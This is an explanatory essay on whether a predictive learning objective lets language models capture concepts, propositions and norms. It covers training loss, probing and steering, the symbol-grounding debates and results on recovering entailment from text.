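# Can one predictive learning objective capture concepts, propositions and norms?

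## One training objective and three kinds of content

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers give it a vast collection of documents, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point in a document it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. During this first stage, nobody tells the network what a word means, which sentences are true or how anyone ought to behave. The finished systems can still answer factual questions, apply words like "cruel" to new cases and give moral advice. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far learning to predict text can explain these abilities.

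The disagreement concerns three kinds of content: concepts, propositions and norms. To have a concept is to be able to sort, infer and think with a word. Someone with the concept of cruelty can recognise a kind of cruel act that nobody has described before, and can infer that somebody suffered from it. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, such as that Vienna is in Austria, and is either true or false. A norm is a standard that requires, permits or forbids conduct, or ranks it as better or worse, such as that one ought not to steal. Norms cause the most trouble because a reader can learn from books that a society forbids theft without accepting the prohibition.

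### The predictive objective

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare the training to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950. One player guesses a hidden text piece by piece, and the other gives the right answer after each wrong guess. In training, the correction is a small change to the parameters that makes the right token more probable next time. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the answers come from the text itself, with no human labels or rewards.

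The number that training tries to lower is the loss. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ), with the sum running over t = 1, …, T

Here the w's are the tokens, T is the number of predictions, and p is the model's probability for the next token given everything before it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A token assigned probability 1 has zero loss, and each halving of the probability adds one bit to that token's loss.

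The formula for the training loss treats a token the same way whether it completes a moral verdict, applies a concept or states a fact. If a document continues "Stealing medicine is morally" with "wrong", a model that gave "wrong" a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.32 bits. At 0.2, the loss would be 2.32 bits. Raising the probability of any correct token from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers its loss by exactly two bits. In "Tormenting a dog for fun is cruel", which applies a concept, giving "cruel" a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 1 bit. In "Vienna is a city in Austria", which states a fact, giving "Austria" 0.95 results in a loss of 0.07 bits. With "wrong" at 0.8, the average loss over the three tokens is 0.47 bits, and the training procedure uses only that average.

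Truth does not enter the formula either. If a careless document puts Vienna in Australia, then "Australia" is the right answer at that point. Disagreement among writers has a similar effect. Say that the sentence about medicine continues with "wrong" seven times in ten and with "permissible" the other three, and that nothing earlier in the documents separates the cases. The lowest attainable loss, about 0.88 bits, then belongs to a model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3. A model that settled on "wrong" with 0.99 and left 0.01 for "permissible" would average about 2 bits. The best predictor reproduces the division of opinion and takes no side in it. (Where the earlier text shows who is writing, the best probabilities shift to suit the writer.)

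The task a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that such a system merely predicts tokens and so cannot grasp anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a small example. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that the network represents the relevant quantities along helix-shaped curves and rotates those curves to compare them. The loss formula determines what training selects for, but no one could have inferred this mechanism from it. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what training produced.

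### From base model to assistant

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early example in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The reply fails to answer the request, but it is a good prediction of the next line in a list of exercises.

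Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a typical sequence for an openly published model. Its developers pretrained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample requests with good responses, and preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

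In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens one by one under the same kind of loss, though only the response tokens count, and people have selected the data to show good answers. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning change the objective itself. A chatbot's refusal to help a thief is therefore weak evidence of what prediction alone can teach, because people may have chosen examples of refusal for it to copy or rewarded it for refusing. Base models are a cleaner test because they have not been through these later stages.

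### Reading and changing a model's internal states

Besides asking a model questions, researchers can examine its internal computations. At every token position, the network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. Each layer revises this list, and the model makes its prediction from the final version. To test whether hidden states contain particular information, researchers collect them for texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels. If the probe succeeds on texts it was not trained on, the hidden states contain that information.

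A property often corresponds to a direction, a line through the space of hidden states along which the property varies. One way to find a direction is by subtraction. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used short moral scenarios that psychologists sort into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To get a direction for care, they averaged the hidden states for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. They then added multiples of this direction to the hidden states while the model was running, a technique called steering, and the model's moral judgments shifted as they had predicted.

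A linear probe reads a property from a model's hidden state h by computing the score w·h, where w is a direction of length one. Steering instead changes the state, replacing h with h + a‖h‖w, where a sets the strength of the push. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three post-trained models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe direction to the plain difference of averages. A direction can therefore be good for reading a property from the hidden state but poor for changing the model's behaviour. Millière and Buckner call a state a representation only if it carries the information and the system uses it. They also require a standard by which the state could be wrong, which no probe can establish.

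### Four senses of "capture"

Writers use "capture" in at least four senses, and whether prediction captures cruelty, the location of Vienna or the norm against theft depends on which sense is meant. A model may reproduce how people use the words, calling cruel what they call cruel. It may represent the distinction between what is cruel and what is not in hidden states that affect its output. Its internal states may be about cruelty or Vienna regardless of how anyone interprets them; philosophers call the connection that makes this so referential grounding. Finally, the content may guide what the model does, so that a model that captures the norm against theft in this sense refrains from stealing, at least when other considerations do not outweigh the norm.

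Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It would reproduce people's use of words perfectly but represent almost nothing. Real systems can fail in the opposite way. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models on statements with and without negation. Probes recovered the truth of the statements almost perfectly from every model's hidden states, but several models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected this. Either the answers or the probes alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of these models.

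In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two networks would give the same answers and the same probe results. In their view, the untrained network would still refer to nothing, because reference depends on a history in which learning selected internal states for keeping track of things in the world. Philosophers who reject that theory of reference will judge the untrained network differently, and no experiment on the two networks could settle the disagreement.

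A shoplifter who can recite the law has the norm in every sense except that it doesn't guide his behavior. A base model is a stranger example. If it were asked to continue a burglar's memoir, it would predict badly if it never had the burglar break into a house. Its command of the norm may be excellent, and may show in how well it writes a character who breaks it.

### Two views, and what an objection is aimed at

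On the sufficiency view, prediction at large scale is enough to capture all three kinds of content. People's words depend on what they know, how they classify things and what they approve of, so proponents argue that anything that predicts new text well without having memorised it must keep track of those causes. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the best-known version, which Ilya Sutskever gave in 2023 as chief scientist of OpenAI. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that gave rise to it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a physics professor answering a student's new question. According to the page, a system that predicts the answer has to anticipate the professor's reasoning, which takes the ability to reason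 about physics. The same should hold for predicting how a judge will rule on a case without precedent.

What a system must learn to predict well depends on how accurate it has to be, since shortcuts may be enough to be right most of the time. For example, making the verb agree with the nearest noun works for most English sentences but fails for "The keys to the cabinet are". Millière and Buckner report that modern models pass that particular test, and Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a reason to expect more such successes. There are vastly more ways to describe a state of the world than there are states to describe, so a network of limited size saves room by keeping track of the states. This argument only supports a tendency, so we have to check case by case how far it has gone in a given model and for which kind of content.

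The added-ingredient view grants much of this but holds that norms need something more. An anthropologist could predict flawlessly what a village will condemn, but that knowledge alone would not make any act wrong in the anthropologist's own eyes or supply a motive to avoid it. On this view, something has to turn the prediction into a standard, and the usual candidates are contact with the world, affect (feeling and emotion) and reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued for reward in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that someone who learns by reward has a definition of the right thing to do and can check advice against it, while language models have no ground truth at all. Taken literally, the claim about language models is too strong, because every next token in pretraining is a ground truth, though only about what somebody wrote. The model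 does not act during pretraining, so there are no consequences of its actions to correct it.

It is easy to misjudge whether a complaint like Sutton's applies to the data or to the objective, because the loss formula doesn't specify what the tokens represent. They can encode image patches, sensor readings from a body or the running score of a game. "It has never seen anyone suffer" is therefore an objection to training on text, and adding video might answer it without changing the formula. An objection to the objective would still hold whatever data were added. For example, a model trained to predict a million records of rewarded and unrewarded acts learns which acts earn reward, but this training doesn't push it to perform them. To do that, training has to aim at increasing the reward, as reinforcement learning does.

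Some objections to the objective challenge only exact wording as the target, not the broader idea of learning by prediction. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, point out that "positioned", "attached" or "put" could replace "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here", yet the standard loss counts them all as errors. When they trained models to predict sets of equivalent words, the word similarities the models learned moved closer to people's judgments. Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, used about 9,000 such sets to spread the credit for a meaning across its possible wordings. Their models, of one to eight billion parameters, improved on tests of knowledge and sentiment and stayed about level on common sense. Both methods use only text and need no human labels or outside reward.

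A third sort of objection would remain whatever the training data and objective. Someone may hold that grasping a norm means consciously feeling its force, and that no computer program feels anything. Adding more text, cameras, a robot body and a reward signal would not answer this objection, because it concerns what kind of thing the system is. Coelho Mollo and Millière's demand for a history can look similar but is much easier to satisfy. On their account, even a brief spell of suitable training would begin to give the accidental copy what it lacks.

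## Concepts, perception and reference

A system that learns from text alone has never seen a chair or heard a dog bark, but its training data contain the words "chair" and "dog" in millions of sentences. According to the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who didn't know the word "stool" but read that people sit on stools, pull them up to a bar and fall off them would guess that a stool is something like a chair.

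### How prediction groups words by use

The crudest way to predict text is to count how often each sequence of words occurs. Schüle points out in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024) that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, modelling ten-word sequences this way could take as many as 10⁵⁰ numbers. A neural network avoids this by giving each token a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. What the network learns about one word then carries over to words with similar vectors.

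The last step of a prediction shows why similar use leads to similar vectors. The model takes the hidden state h at the current position, compares it with the vector u(w) of each token w, and turns the results into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(h · u(w)) / Σ exp(h · u(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v

Suppose the next token is "chair". To lower the loss, training changes the vectors by a small step η:

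u(chair) → u(chair) + η(1 − p(chair))h

u(v) → u(v) − ηp(v)h, for every other token v

The vector for "chair" therefore moves towards the hidden state of each context in which "chair" came next. "Stool" comes next in many of the same contexts, so its vector moves in much the same directions and ends up nearby, without anyone having to label either word as furniture.

This kind of nearness reflects how words are used, which is not quite the same as what they mean. "Hot" and "cold" both fit after "the water was too", so their vectors can be close even though the words are opposites. Many words also have several uses, so the network revises each vector based on the surrounding words. In Schüle's example, "play" gets one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

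### How closely models' concepts match people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales for which large groups of people had already given ratings. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how good or bad, how exciting or how easy to imagine something is. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience, for example, a flower by smelling it or moving the torso.

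The researchers checked whether a model ranked the words on each scale in the same order as people did. They also treated each word's ratings as a point in space and checked whether the distances between the model's points matched those from people's ratings. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is much closer to noodles because they taste and look alike.

The benchmark was the agreement between one person and another. On the non-sensorimotor scales, 16 of the 28 comparisons gave no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action, and all six involved GPT-4. The results were less uniform when distances were compared. For OpenAI's two models, the sensory scores were only 0.13 standard deviations below the non-sensorimotor ones, while the motor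 scores were 1.87 below. For Google's two models, both were more than two standard deviations below. Bodily action may be hard to learn from text because people seldom describe details such as what the torso does when someone picks a flower.

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the newer models improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale related to sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. On concreteness, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4. On valence (how good or bad a thing seems), GPT-3.5 had already reached 0.90 without images, which left little room for improvement.

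This is weak evidence that the images were responsible, because the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways, mostly undisclosed. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text alone, did about as well as GPT-4. All of these models had also been post-trained, so none of the results isolates the effect of prediction.

### Recognising a feature and bringing it to mind

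Rating scales specify which feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested which features models mention without that cue. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. They then sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and other internal states, social content, and mere verbal association. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe.

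People drew 32.5 per cent of their answers from emotions and internal states, and 26 per cent from verbal association. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 13.5 and 48.1 per cent. The researchers also checked whether models and people gave each type of answer to the same words. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. The people were German speakers and the models worked from English translations, which may account for some of the gap. But a second experiment with other words and categories produced almost the same result (0.37 against 0.92).

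When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, morality, colour and eleven other dimensions, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words used in both this task and a property-listing task, the models averaged 78 per cent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 per cent when listing properties. The models evidently have much of the information but use it less than people do when not asked for it. In one small model, strengthening an internal feature linked to internal states raised the share of answers about those states by 9.4 percentage points.

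Part of the shortfall may come from post-training rather than prediction. For two small models, the researchers could compare the base model with its post-trained version. Both base models were closer to people (0.41 against 0.37, and 0.45 against 0.36) and mentioned internal states more often. The comparison is rough, because base models need worked examples to do the task and the choice of examples shifts their answers. Still, it suggests that post-training removes some of the emotional content that models learn through prediction. Models with vision did slightly worse than the most similar text-only models.

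### What people blind from birth know about colour

Studies of people blind from birth also test how much language can convey. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University asked blind and sighted people to order or sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour. Colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words, so the blind participants had not simply memorised descriptions. They seemed to infer an animal's appearance from its kind, judging for instance that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

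The group's *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021) distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. A banana's colour depends on the kind of fruit it is and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, whereas a car's colour depends on the buyer's taste.

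Language can therefore give a learner a working theory of something they have never perceived. The parallel with language models is imperfect, because blind people have touch, hearing and a body, and they learn from far less language. Xu and colleagues note that touch and sight reveal some of the same things about objects. The blind participants do not know what yellow looks like, but when one of them says that a banana is yellow, the word refers to the colour yellow, so a speaker can refer to a colour without ever having seen it.

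### Do text and images yield the same structure?

If text carries so much of the world's structure, networks that learn from text and networks that learn from pictures should arrange concepts in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys evidence that they do. In one experiment it describes, Schnaus and colleagues matched an image model's categories to a language model's words using only the distances within each model, with no captioned pictures to connect them. The resulting classifier put 51.1 per cent of images in the correct category out of ten, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Roads and Love found that such matching gets easier as the number of concepts grows, because each concept has its own pattern of similarities to all the others.

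Huh and colleagues explain the convergence with what they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They assume that text and pictures are both records of the same underlying events. A common training method pushes the product of two vectors towards the pointwise mutual information of the events they stand for:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If dogs and leashes each appear in 1 per cent of scenes and appear together in 0.5 per cent, their PMI is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. When each event has exactly one description and one picture, the PMI values are the same for text and images, and a network trained on text and one trained on images end up with the same arrangement of representations, apart from a rotation.

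Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure but doubt that it reveals what reality is fundamentally like. Much writing doesn't record observations. The words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have matching neighbours, and so do pictures of dragons, although dragons don't exist. The structure might also come from the training methods, from human brains or from conditions on Earth, since people produced all the data. The dragon example also shows that a concept can have a stable place in a shared structure without referring to anything.

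### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could refer to anything, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unknown word leads only to more unknown words. As Coelho Mollo and Millière present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A symbolic program handles symbols only by their shapes and connects them only to other symbols.
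2. Connections among symbols cannot by themselves determine what any symbol stands for in the world.
3. So whatever the program's symbols mean, they mean only to the people who interpret them.

Harnad's remedy was to tie symbols to representations that come from the senses.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, cuts the cable and begins to answer in place of each correspondent. The octopus knows which signals tend to follow which, but has never encountered a coconut as the thing that "coconut" names. The argument can be put like this:

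1. A model that trains on text alone has access only to the forms of words.
2. Meaning connects those forms to what speakers intend to communicate, usually about things outside language.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from the forms alone (a claim that also has formal versions).
4. So a model that trains on text alone does not learn meaning.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they strengthen the story: the islanders never notice that the octopus is answering their messages. The prediction about behaviour has failed, but whether the octopus's signals are about coconuts remains an open question.

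### How a text-trained model might refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin their reply by separating five things that people call grounding. One is referential grounding in the sense already introduced, such as the link between "Paris" and the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects "football" to stored sights, sounds and kicking movements. Relational grounding connects a word to other words, as "bachelor" to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they are talking about the same thing, and epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as a medical database. All except referential grounding link representations to other representations, so they leave the question of how any of these connect to the world. This applies to Harnad's remedy as well, because a stored image of a dog also needs something to make it an image of a dog. (Logical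 words such as "and" may be an exception, since their role in inference may be all there is to their meaning.)

They then take two conditions for referential grounding from theories of how brain states represent things. The first is that the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. This is not enough, because every effect carries some information about its cause, and a representation must also be capable of being wrong, which smoke is not. The second condition is therefore that evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carried that information, which gives the state the function of carrying it. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why animals still have hearts. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion activates them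 where there is no edge.

A text-trained model can satisfy the first condition indirectly, because people wrote the text and the world shaped what they wrote. People also rely on indirect links, as when they talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. In a 2026 restatement, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from people in relying on such links for everything.

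The second condition is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards only the right token. Preference training is the more straightforward way to meet it. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then preserves internal states that help the model produce accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. One objection is that such a small part of training could hardly determine whether there is meaning at all. The reply is that meaning doesn't depend on impressive performance. A simple animal can have states that are about things, and a few training steps can give a state a new function.

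Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pretraining alone. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Its hidden states encoded which squares held the current player's discs and which held the opponent's. When researchers changed that encoding to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board had helped the network predict, so on this theory it became those states' function. But Othello has a fixed board and strict rules, while ordinary text is much messier, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction has this effect in limited domains.

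On this account, adding cameras or a robot body to a model does not guarantee that its states refer to anything. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, may have no states selected for tracking anything beyond what the matching requires. The robot system SayCan uses a language model that does not learn from whether the robot's actions succeed, so the robot's body does not affect what the model's states refer to. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series models, whose training connects perception and action with success.

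### Objections about history and intention

Cojocariu (2026) replies in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that this theory of function gained its credibility from cases of animals without language, whose internal states evolution selected because they helped the animals feed and flee. A language model's training instead selects for linguistic adequacy, so any connection the model has to the world derives from its human raters and the people who wrote its training text.

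The preference route has a weakness, because raters reward what they believe to be accurate. If they share a mistake, training will favour it, and the internal states that survive will track the raters' opinions rather than the facts. Those states are tied more closely to the world when raters check answers against the facts, or when a robot's success provides the signal. The model's dependence on other people is a less serious problem, since a child who learns about uranium at school also depends on others. But the child has many other concepts that came from direct contact with things, and a text-trained model has none of that kind.

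Cojocariu also claims that no test conducted in language can distinguish genuine grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If so, the poor match between models and people on lists of properties is not evidence against grounding either. Experiments like the one on Othello-GPT go further than questioning a model. Researchers change an internal state and observe the effects, which can show what the state tracks and how the network uses it. For Cojocariu, this would still not be enough to show grounding, because grounding is an organism's felt encounter with a world that matters to it.

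Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions and beliefs. They claim that language models lack these, so their outputs mean nothing. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes that this is what Sita means. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that the speaker's intention settles what "bat" means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, because the sounds or letters alone don't settle which language's conventions apply. For instance, "boot" can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada.

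To show that models lack such intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is in play. This is true of the vector that enters the network but false of the hidden states that the network computes from it, as Schüle's example of "play" illustrates. The error matters because their account requires only an implicit intention, which is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour and need not be a conscious plan. Sita has such an intention because a thought about the mammal explains the choice of words. A model would have something similar if it had different internal states for flying bats and cricket bats, and these led to different sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such states track only patterns of words. Whether they do is the question about reference that Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to answer,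 and an appeal to intentions doesn't settle it.

Other philosophers deny that reference needs any specific intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that someone who reads a false claim about the mathematician Peano on an unreliable website, and repeats it, still refers to Peano, because the name has a history of use in a community. A model that learns from that community's texts could inherit its references in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's example of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person no longer uses the name to refer to the emperor, so they conclude that inheriting a reference takes an intention to keep it. The example shows that a new intention can change what a name refers to, but it is less clear that keeping the old reference always requires an intention.

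They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts were statistically identical to ours, training would produce the same model. This shows that the model's parameters alone do not fix what its words mean, which Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept, since on their theory meaning depends largely on history. It is also hard to imagine the texts staying the same. If just "rain" and "sunshine" swapped meanings, people would start writing about taking umbrellas out in the sunshine. Many words would have to change meaning together to leave every pattern intact. Roads and Love found that each concept has its own pattern of similarities, which suggests that few such changes are possible.

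### Objections to text and objections to prediction

The poor match on sensory and motor ratings is evidence against relying on text rather than against predictive learning, since a network can also learn to predict video, touch or the signals from a robot's joints. The octopus is also limited by its data. If it could watch the islands, it could still learn by prediction.

The complaint that pretraining selects for the word a writer used, whether or not it was true, does not apply in the same way to a network that predicts the next image from a camera. If the network predicts that a ball will roll left and it rolls right, the prediction is wrong because of what the ball did, not what someone wrote about it. Part of this apparent defect of prediction therefore comes from predicting what people write.

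Hattiangadi and Schoubye require intentions, which counts more directly against prediction. A network can predict sentences or images perfectly without producing any of them in order to tell someone something, and adding more kinds of data would not change that. Cojocariu requires an organism with concerns of its own. That rules out more than systems that learn from text or by prediction, because it would also exclude a system that learned from reward.

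The word "cruel" is a harder case than "chair" or "yellow" because philosophers disagree about whether moral words pick out any feature of the world. If cruelty is not such a feature, no internal state can have the function of tracking it. The evaluative side of the word may still be among the easier things to learn, since models recover from text how good or bad people find a thing far better than they recover what it takes to kick or grasp it.

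## Propositions, truth and entailment

Someone who has the concepts of a city and a country can sort places into the two groups without claiming anything. "Vienna is in Austria" does make a claim, and if the claim is true, certain other sentences have to be true too, such as "Austria contains at least one city". The first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second is true in every situation in which the first is. (Moral sentences also turn up in arguments and conditionals, though philosophers dispute whether they express propositions.)

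Linguists often model the proposition a sentence expresses as the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true. For example, suppose there are four worlds, in which John has zero, one, two or three cats. "John has at least two cats" is true in the last two worlds, and "John has a cat" is true in the last three. The first set is contained in the second, so the first sentence entails the second. Since the training loss does not measure truth, a model can learn about truth and entailment only through their effects on what people write.

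### What a learner can recover from assertions

Programmers leave such a trace when they test their code. A line like "assert x == 3" halts the program if x is not 3, and programmers want their tests to pass, so most assertions in a body of code are true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could recover from assertions alone. They gave it an assertion oracle, which provides far more information than any real collection of code would. The oracle takes two expressions and the code around them, and returns whether the two have the same value there. The learner can query it any finite number of times.

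The learner has to produce a representation of each expression. A second program, with no access to the oracle, then has to tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. If the second program can always do this, the learner has emulated the language.

Emulation is possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is 8 in every context. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, query the oracle about whether each one equals "2+6", and store the position of the first match. Every expression with the value 8 gets the same position, and no other expression does. The learner can therefore tell whether two expressions are equal by comparing their positions, without ever learning what the number eight is.

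Variables break strong transparency, because "x+6" is 8 after "x = 2" and 9 after "x = 3". To show that emulation can then fail, Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages that work like Python but include a symbol M for a hidden number that may be infinite. Each program contains some number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M. The learner has to represent the function and the word "True" so that the second program can tell for which n they have the same value.

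If M is infinite, the function always returns True and the oracle always reports a match. The learner stops after finitely many queries, and the largest n it has tried is, say, 1,000. If M had been 1,001, every reply would have been the same, so the learner would have produced the same representations. But for n = 2,000 the function returns True in the first language and False in the second, so the representations must be wrong for at least one language.

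This proof works only if n has no upper limit. As Merrill and colleagues point out, a learner that knows an upper limit on n can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for a limit of one million. Their definition also allows no errors. It makes the value of an expression depend only on the surrounding text, whereas what "the dog" refers to often depends on which dog is in the room. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect the extra complexity of those languages to make the task harder, if anything.

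The theorem also supports the octopus argument less than it may seem to. Someone who could run the programs on a real computer, but only finitely many times, would see True each time and face the same problem as the learner. The learner fails because finite evidence cannot settle a question about infinitely many cases, and contact with the world would not remove that limit.

### Entailment and what people leave unsaid

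People also leave traces of entailment when they choose what to say next. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with an artificially simple speaker, who picks sentences at random from those the speaker believes. If sentence x entails sentence y, then y is true in every world where x is, so after saying x the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, there are worlds where x is true and y is false. A speaker who believes they are in one of those worlds never says y, which lowers its overall probability. So:

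x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with x and continues with y. The left side is about meaning, while the right side uses only the probabilities of texts, which a perfect language model would provide.

Their more realistic speaker follows the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, and tries to be both informative and brief. The probability of saying y after x is proportional to

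exp(α · I(y | x, w) − c(y))

where w is what the speaker believes, I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already heard x, c is the cost of saying y (its length, for example), and α sets how much information matters. After "I have two cats", this speaker may well say "One is orange" but will rarely say "I have a cat", since the listener already knows that. An entailed sentence is as redundant as a repetition, so the test compares the two:

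E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The dollar sign marks the end of a text. The first two terms compare how likely y is to follow x with how likely the text is to end after x, and the last two make the same comparison for y following itself. If x entails y, then y adds no information in either position, so the two comparisons cancel and E is zero. But Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen noted in an erratum that E can also be near zero for rare pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other, so a value near zero does not guarantee entailment.

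The result applies to an ideal model, but real models have to estimate these probabilities from data. Merrill and colleagues calculate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on how likely someone is to say the same thing twice in a row. People seldom do that, so a model can estimate this probability badly with almost no effect on its loss.

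In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using four broad collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and it generally did so better for models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences were more likely to follow, while the theory predicts that they should be less likely. Only some special cases, such as sentences built around "and" and "or", fitted the original version better.

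The most likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles allow. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, reviews, news and other sources. The rate at which the first five entailed the sixth ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a news collection. They estimated that a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 22,000. People repeat points for emphasis, and they draw conclusions. One restaurant reviewer described the oysters as watery and too salty, then added that they were disappointing.

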